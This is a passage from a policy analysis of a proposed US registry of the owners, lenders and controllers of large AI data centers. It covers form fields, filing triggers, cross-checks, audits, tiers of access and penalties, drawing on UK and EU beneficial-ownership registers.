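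**Titles.** The form could have separate boxes for the owner of the buildings and the owner of the chips. With a single "owner" box, one filer at a campus like Abilene might name the owner of the buildings and another the owner of the chips. Separate boxes would add almost no work, since each company knows what it holds title to. They would not show whether a court would treat a sale-leaseback as a loan, so the company that owns the chips would also have to say how the tenant accounts for the lease.

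**Chain.** This is one of the most useful fields and one of the slowest to complete. It would take longer than the 11 hours FinCEN estimates for a complex owner, because the filer would also need a diagram showing the percentages of votes and profits at each link. Those two percentages differ greatly for Indiana's fund manager. In an example from the Commonwealth of Australia, one company holds 10 percent of an owner and a second company holds 10 percent of the first. The owner must name both, although the second company's multiplied share is only 1 percent. The chain would not show whether someone in it had secretly lent their name to another investor.

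**Control.** Officials would learn from this field about the sovereign fund's veto, which ownership percentages don't show. The Australian test covers votes, vetoes, appointments, and influence over the business plan or major spending, contracts and loans. It has no minimum for votes, so read literally it would include a person with one share. The specimen form would exclude ordinary votes below 5 percent but include special rights at any percentage. Lawyers would have to read every side letter, which would probably take several days the first time. They would still miss an investor whose influence comes from an unwritten promise to finance the next building.

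**State links.** This field would identify the government behind the sovereign fund and any official on its board. The filer would have to collect personal details from directors abroad, so the field should cover only directors and the most senior executives. It would still miss some ties. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. If the officials were right, a form about shareholders would not have revealed this, and an agent would be unlikely to declare it if asked directly.

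**Lenders.** Australia exempts lenders that hold an interest only as security, even after they enforce it, so a foreign lender that foreclosed on a building there would not have to file as its owner. Field 7 would show the credit fund's 55 percent of the Indiana loan and its right to replace the operator. The agent bank keeps the list of lenders, but the project companies may need a new clause in the loan agreement to see it. A lender can also pass its risk and some of its influence to another investor by private contract while staying on the list.

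**Leases.** Officials could use the dates in field 8 to anticipate when control of the chips might change. A lawyer could copy the main terms from each lease in an hour or two. If a lease includes an option to renew, officials would have to wait to learn whether the tenant stays.

**Access.** Australian owners must explain whether anyone they appointed to the site's governing body can reach the systems that run it, including in extraordinary circumstances. The specimen form would extend this question to contractors, so the German engineers would appear. After the November 2026 elections, the Trump administration separately issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Field 9 would cover administrators but not customers, who can use the machines without controlling them.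 The operator would need to keep its access list current, which careful operators already do. It would list companies and countries rather than individual engineers, whose names would help an attacker more than an official.

### Owners that are hard to name

Passive investors should have less to file. Each pension fund in Indiana would take up one line with its name, country and percentage, and the fund manager would certify that it had no veto, board seat or access to technical information. The sovereign fund could not use this short entry because it has a veto. Several small passive investors might still act together, which is why the Australian Act adds up the stakes of "associates" such as relatives, business partners and anyone acting in concert. But the Act also makes an investor the associate of any company in which it holds an interest, however small, so a large pension fund would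 be an associate of nearly every company on the stock exchange. A registry would only need to add up the stakes of investors that have agreed to act together or answer to the same state.

The ownership chain has to end at a listed company, even if there is no individual owner at the top. The operator would describe itself as widely held, list shareholders with more than 5 percent, and report any special rights that a state has. It can take most of those names from public securities filings. This rule would miss a state that held 4 percent of the shares through each of two outside managers, unless the managers disclosed their client.

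The Cayman feeder fund is the hardest case. Its manager may have promised its investors confidentiality, and the American fund manager may have no right to learn their names. The Australian Act excuses filers that have used their "best endeavours" to obtain information and failed, though they must produce evidence of their efforts if they rely on this excuse in penalty proceedings. An investor could abuse such an excuse by choosing a fund that never answers requests for information.

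The specimen form would let the feeder's manager send the names straight to the registry agency, so that neither the American manager nor the operator saw them. If the feeder's manager refused, the entry would read "25 percent unidentified" and give the feeder's name and the steps taken to find out more. Officials would then know how large the unidentified share was and would not mistake it for American money. Nobody with a veto, a board seat or a step-in right could stay unidentified, because whoever granted the right signed a contract with the holder. New funds could write consent to disclosure into their partnership agreements, but older funds would need time to renegotiate theirs.

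### When a new filing is due

Australian owners and operators have 30 days to correct an entry after an event makes it wrong or incomplete. That general rule is hard to apply to a fund whose percentages change every month, so the specimen form would have a fixed list of events:

- a sale of the land, a building, the power plant or the chips, or of a company that controls any of them
- a new operator, main tenant or company with administrative access
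- an investor's stake rising or falling past 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent
- a new veto, board seat or other special right at any percentage
- a default, the use of a step-in right, or a lender gaining the power to instruct the agent
- a lease that ends early or that the tenant renews, or a tenant's purchase of the chips
- a different state body taking charge of an investor
- a change of more than 10 percent in the site's computing power

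Smaller changes, such as a pension fund going from 11 to 12 percent, could wait for a regular update. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers confirm or correct their entries in a model register twice a year, and the same interval would work here.

Thirty days is too long to wait for a report of a change in operator or administrative access. New staff could have keys and passwords within a week, so these changes should be reported within three business days. The Australian rule also excuses a company from reporting an event if a second event within 30 days makes the information out of date. A foreign contractor could run a site for three weeks and hand it back without appearing in the register. The exception saves paperwork on share transfers, but it should not cover changes in operator or access.

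The registry also needs a final entry for each site. The BIS draft would have required a company that no longer met the thresholds to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. A registry could add a question about where the chips went, which the owner should be able to answer from its sales or shipping records.

### Three versions of the form

A legislature could choose a much shorter form. The table shows what officials would learn about the Indiana campus if they asked only for the operator and its ultimate parent, asked for every owner with a multiplied share of at least 10 percent, or used the whole specimen form.

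| Fact about the campus | Operator and parent | Owners of 10% or more | Full chain, control and financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed American company runs it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An American manager votes for all three buildings | No | No, as its share is 1% | Yes |
| The sovereign fund has 30% of the buildings | No | Yes | Yes |
| The sovereign fund can veto the operator | No | No | Yes |
| The sovereign fund has 8% of the chip company | No | No | Yes |
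| Four pension funds have 11% each | No | Yes | Yes |
| A feeder fund has 25% | No | Its name | Its name, and that its investors are unidentified |
| The operator leases the chips | No | The chip company and its main owner | Also the end date and options |
| A foreign fund holds 55% of the loan | No | No | Yes |
| A German supplier can stop the cooling | No | No | Yes |

The shortest version of the form might take the operator an hour to complete. It would give officials an emergency contact, but the campus would look entirely American to them. Asking for the project companies' ultimate parent as well would not change that, because the operator would probably name the American fund manager.

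The middle version lists more names but is less useful than it looks. Officials would learn that the sovereign fund held 30 percent but not whether it was passive. They would also get the names of four pension funds with no influence, but not those of the manager or the lender. If the sovereign fund cut its stake to 9 percent but kept its veto, it would no longer appear in the register.

With the full version, an official could see that the sovereign fund has a stake in both the buildings and the chips, and that both the fund and the foreign lender can affect who runs the site. By FinCEN's estimate of 11 hours each, the five filers would need about 55 hours for the middle version. The full one might take them 300 hours the first time. That is a guess, but BIS expected its 2024 scheme, which covered AI models as well as clusters, to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or at least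 333 hours each if no more than 15 had to report. At $500 an hour, 300 hours would cost $150,000, or 0.005 percent of the Indiana construction loan.

The full form would put the names of everyone who can stop a large AI site in one file, which is a better objection to it than cost. McKernon and colleagues argue that a registry of AI models should collect only the information it needs, and the same principle favors a shorter form for smaller sites. A government could ask sites of 50 megawatts or more for their operator and its parent, and use the full form only above 10^20 operations per second. If Congress would accept only one addition to the shortest version, the question about control would add the most, provided it covered lenders. The form would then have to name the fund manager, the sovereign fund and the foreign lender, whatever their shares.

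## Checking the answers, protecting them and enforcing the duty

Most checks on a declaration work only if somebody else has recorded the same fact for another purpose. If the fund manager in Indiana lied about who owned the land, an official could find out in minutes from the county's deeds. But the manager could complete every field of the form and still leave out the sovereign fund's veto over the operator. The veto is in a side letter that only the parties have seen, so an official couldn't discover the omission from public records.

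| Answer on the form | Records to compare | What officials would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the land and buildings | Deeds, tax rolls, building permits | A sale of the holding company |
| Size of the site | The utility's meter readings, air permits for an on-site power plant | How much of the power goes to AI chips |
| Owner of the chips | Sellers' invoices, UCC notices, customs entries | A later private sale |
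| Lenders | Recorded mortgages, the agent bank's list | Risk that a lender has passed on by private contract |
| Foreign investors | CFIUS notices, farmland filings | Investments that nobody had to file |
| Vetoes and board seats | The contracts themselves | Unwritten promises |

Customs entries may not identify who owns the servers, because they name the importer, which may be a server manufacturer or a distributor. Officials would then have to trace serial numbers through the sellers' invoices to find the owner.

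Officials could also check the separate filers' answers against one another. The Indiana operator's contract may specify whose consent the project companies need to replace the operator. If the operator declared the sovereign fund's veto and the fund manager did not, officials would know which contract to ask for.

The United Kingdom has enough records to test this kind of matching on a large scale. Since August 2022, overseas companies that own land there have had to name their beneficial owners on a public Register of Overseas Entities. In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) compared the register with land records for 152,000 properties in England and Wales and could not match 10 percent of them to any entry. They estimated that 6 to 9 percent of the properties belonged to companies that had illegally failed to register, and attributed the other failed matches to poor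 data. In *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026), the think tank Tax Policy Associates reported misspelled company names, and a wrong or missing postcode for about a quarter of nearly 100,000 properties. A compute registry could avoid much of this trouble by recording parcel numbers, company numbers and utility accounts from the start.

### Reports from banks and utilities, and audits

British banks, lawyers and accountants must tell the company registrar, Companies House, when its records on a customer's owners differ from their own. Since April 2023 they have had to report only differences that they can reasonably link to money laundering, terrorist financing or an attempt to conceal the customer's business (the government's *Changes to reporting material discrepancies to Companies House*, 2023). Lawyers do not have to look for discrepancies or report privileged information (the Law Society's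 *Where do I report a discrepancy*). Supervisors at ICAEW, an accountancy body, found that some firms had failed to report material discrepancies (*Reporting discrepancies in the PSC register*).

The British test would be too narrow for a compute registry because a manager could omit a sovereign fund without laundering any money. A construction lender should have to report any difference between its own records and the declaration. A utility knows less about owners, but it could report every new customer above 50 megawatts that has no registry number. That would help officials find sites whose owners have filed nothing.

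Audits are the main way to check control rights, because an auditor can demand the side letters. Advani and colleagues recommend a mix of random and targeted checks. If officials audited one site in ten at random each year, a site with a false entry would have a 41 percent chance of being audited within five years, the length of the xAI chip leases (1 − 0.9^5). Auditing one in four would raise the chance to 76 percent. The UK would struggle to audit the 33,140 overseas companies on its register at these rates, but a US agency could manage it for a few hundred campuses.

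### What identity checks have achieved

On November 18, 2025, Companies House began compulsory identity checks for directors and "people with significant control" (PSCs), roughly the British equivalent of beneficial owners. A biometric passport from any country is acceptable, according to the government's page *Verify your identity for Companies House*.

A year later, around 90 percent of live companies had complied, Companies House reported in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) puts the share at 88.1 percent and reports 12.18 million verified appointments, or 85.55 percent of those due. These figures measure compliance with the identity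 rules, but a company can comply while giving a false account of its owners.

Owners were slower than directors to verify their identities. At the end of June 2026, 42 percent of PSCs and 55 percent of directors had done so, according to Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). Different deadlines may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that a company cannot make its annual filing until all its directors have verified, but commits no offense if a PSC fails to. Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) found no publicized action against a PSC by early November.

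The British checks do not yet cover limited partnerships, corporate directors or the officers of companies that control other companies, as Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* explains. Checks on people who file for a company will start in November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026). A US registry would need to cover partnerships and corporate owners, because most investors in an AI campus use them.

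A passport check shows that a person exists but doesn't show whether they own the company. Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2023), based on filings by 19,790 overseas companies, advised Companies House to watch for nominees, who lend their names to the real owners.

### When the top of the chain is abroad

Essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public for 71 percent of the properties that Advani and colleagues studied. LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) reports that even law enforcement agencies did not know who the owners were for 35 percent. The government objected that the register was meant to identify the owners of the overseas company, who may differ from the people who benefit from the property. Even by that narrower standard, the government lacked essential information for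 31 percent of properties.

The Sovereign Group's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* reports that in 87 percent of the cases where the public could not see the owner, the law did not require the information. Trusts were the biggest cause. A US registry that defined "owner" poorly could therefore miss many of the people it was meant to find, even with full compliance.

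In January 2026, Tax Policy Associates found that the real owner was hidden in 44 percent of cases. The owner had not registered in 8 percent, named only a foreign company in 5 percent, claimed to have no beneficial owner in 10 percent and named only trustees in 21 percent. The trustee figure depends on a reading of the law that the trust industry rejects. Without the trustee cases, the total would be 23 percent.

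One Jersey company mistakenly named a Bermuda company in the Brookfield investment group as its beneficial owner. Tax Policy Associates thinks the correct answer was probably "nobody", because Brookfield's shares are so widely held. The public learned more from the mistake than it would have from the correct answer, which is a good reason for a registry to ask for the companies in the chain as well as the individuals.

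Suppose the Cayman feeder fund in Indiana listed a trustee as an investor but concealed the person instructing the trustee. The trustee would pass an identity check. American deeds, loan files and utility records would not mention the arrangement, and US officials would normally need help from Cayman authorities to get the trust's papers. A sovereign fund is easier to identify because its state seldom hides the connection, but officials may still be unable to tell which ministry directs it.

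Officials can put more of the burden on companies within reach of American courts. They could require the fund manager to keep its investors' documents in the United States and certify what it did to check them. Foreign registers can help with simpler questions, such as whether a company still exists. By March 2026, Companies House had used its powers to mark 339 overseas companies as dissolved or otherwise defunct (*Third progress report*, 2026).

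### Who could see the register

A 2018 European Union directive required member states to let any member of the public look up a company's beneficial owners, including their names, nationalities, countries of residence, and months and years of birth. On November 22, 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement in two cases from Luxembourg. An owner in one of the cases had argued that public disclosure put him at risk of kidnapping and violence when he traveled.

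The court held that open access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went further than the fight against money laundering strictly required. Anyone could copy details published online and pass them on. The Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court did not accept that difficulty as a reason to give everyone access. It said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed their registers to the public.

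Directive (EU) 2024/1640 replaced open access with a legitimate-interest test. It presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics have a legitimate interest if their work relates to preventing money laundering or terrorist financing. Member states had until July 10, 2026, to put these rules into national law. A researcher who studies the concentration of computing power might not qualify, so a compute registry would need its own list of accepted purposes.

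An application process can also leave very few people with access. The UK still publishes most of its ownership data but withholds most information about trusts. It began accepting applications to see that information in August 2025, after a consultation that the International Bar Association covered in *UK government consults on access to trust data*. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight.

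The EU ruling does not bind the United States, and it protects individuals more than institutions. Most names in the Indiana chain belong to companies, pension funds and a state, so a US registry could publish many of them without revealing personal details such as birth dates. The tiers below are one possible arrangement, which no government is known to have proposed.

| Who could look | What they would see | Nearest model |
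|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The site's county and size band, the operator, the owners of the land, buildings and chips, their ultimate parents, and any state investor | Texas's list of tax-exempt data centers |
| Approved journalists, researchers and local officials | The full chain, with percentages and a short description of each veto | The EU's 2024 directive |
| Federal agencies with a stated need | Passport details, contracts, loan terms, chip serial numbers and the list of companies with access | CFIUS files |

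Site security is a strong reason to protect the list of companies that can enter the halls or stop the cooling, because a saboteur could use it to choose a target. The agency could store that list on a separate system, so that one break-in would not expose the whole form. Hiding the owner's name would do little for site security, since anyone can see a 300-megawatt campus from the road. Trade secrecy matters most for lease dates and loan terms, which could show a rival when a cluster might become available or when its owner would be short of money.

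### The dispute over nondisclosure agreements

Many local governments have agreed to keep even the developer's name secret. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to the AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a campaigning guide for officials. Developers argue that publicity would tip off competitors and affect negotiations over tax incentives. A landowner who knows that the buyer is a large cloud company can also ask for a higher price.

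These reasons are sound while a company is choosing a site, but they weaken once it has the land and wants a permit. Residents then have to judge whether the company will keep its promises, which is difficult if they know only the name of a new Delaware LLC. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing who was behind it. Pima County, Arizona, has a useful compromise in which its nondisclosure agreements expire 90 days before a public body votes, and all details then become public.

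AI Now wants developers to name every company involved, including shell companies and financiers, and wants states to stop them from calling those names trade secrets. That seems right for the main owners and lenders but could be unworkable for every investor in a fund. In *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative*, Collins prefers a voluntary system for power and water data that would leave out customers' names, chip counts and sensitive security details. His plan might settle some local arguments about water, but it does not cover ownership.

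A federal registry would help residents only if owners first filed before the county approved the campus, which happens years before the machines start running. Owners should therefore have to file the public part of the form with the first major permit application and add the chip owner later.

### Which penalties would work

The table applies penalties from existing laws and proposals to a hypothetical owner of a $1 billion building who files ten weeks late. None of these penalties was written for a compute registry.

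| Sanction | Borrowed from | Result after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a day | Top rate in S.5054 | $7 million |
| $1 million a day | Top rate in Vindman's bill | $70 million |
| 0.1% of value a week | Present farmland rule | $10 million |
| 1.5% of value a week | Proposed farmland rule | About $150 million |
| Block on sales and loans | UK Register of Overseas Entities | The owner cannot easily sell or refinance |
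| Refusal of permits or chip licenses | Local permits and export controls | Expansion stops |
| Forced sale | CFIUS | The owner may lose the building |

A penalty set as a percentage of an asset's value grows with the asset, so a company with a $6 billion building cannot treat it as a small fee. But the government has to collect the money. By March 2026, Companies House had issued 445 penalties, worth £23 million, to overseas companies that failed to register, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. Tax Policy Associates reports that Companies House collected only 14 of 444 fines in the first two years.

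The first three directors convicted of skipping the identity checks received fines of only £80 to £307, ABC Money reports. One of them had verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before her court date, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026). The prospect of a hearing may have mattered more to her than the fine.

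Blocking transactions seems to have worked better, at least in getting companies to register. Tax Policy Associates found that 9 percent of owners who bought before 2023 had failed to register, compared with 1 percent of those who bought in 2025. It credits property lawyers and lenders, who now insist on registration. But over the same period, the share claiming to have no beneficial owner rose from 9 to 19 percent. Lenders can check that a company is registered far more easily than they can check whether its answers are true.

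A US registry could do the same by barring large chip deliveries and loan closings that lack a valid registry number. Officials would still have to audit the answers. They should be slower to revoke a working site's permit, because that could shut down a tenant that had filed correctly. If one investor refuses to identify itself, the law could suspend that investor's votes and payments until it answers. British company law already lets companies do this to shareholders who ignore questions about ownership. A forced sale makes sense only for deliberate concealment of dangerous control, and it can take a long time, as it did in the Jupiter Systems case.

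### Whether Congress has to act

The government could probably build part of a registry under existing law. BIS based its 2024 draft rule on the Defense Production Act and could add ownership questions to a similar rule if that act is in force. But the act limits the penalty for willfully refusing to answer to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, and it restricts the publication of confidential answers. Treasury could also restore some Corporate Transparency Act reports.

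Agencies can also require answers from companies that request benefits such as faster permits, federal land or export licenses. But a developer that builds on private land with chips bought from an American supplier might need none of these benefits.

The full form would almost certainly need a new statute. Congress would have to impose duties on investors and lenders who don't operate the data centers, authorize penalties large enough to deter violations, and decide which answers the public may see. It could also define "owner" in the statute rather than leave an agency to defend its own definition in court. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases, so the new penalties would matter most for owners who file nothing.

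### Would disclosure drive investors away?

Opponents can fairly say that some investors already answer these questions. A sovereign fund might describe the same chain of companies to CFIUS, the Agriculture Department and the FCC. The registry could accept copies of those filings, ask only for changes and let each investor use one entry for all its sites. This would remove most duplication for frequent filers, but a small fund with a single data center would still have new work.

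The objection that disclosure would deter foreign investment is harder to test. Some investors have lawful reasons for privacy, and a pension fund choosing between Ohio and Ontario might prefer whichever requires less paperwork.

The British evidence is mixed and indirect. A Jersey company paid £793 million for a London property in October 2025, three years after the overseas register opened, so the rules have not stopped large purchases. But 2,885 overseas companies had left the register by March 2026, and the published count does not show whether they sold because of the disclosure rules. Nobody is known to have measured the rules' effect on data centers.

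CFIUS is a closer comparison. Foreign investors still file notices containing more personal and financial detail than most of the specimen form requires, and some of the most frequent filers volunteered for the longer Known Investor questionnaire. But CFIUS keeps their answers secret and can give them a safe harbor. This suggests that investors will tolerate detailed questions if they get something in return, and that publication is the part of a registry most likely to deter them.
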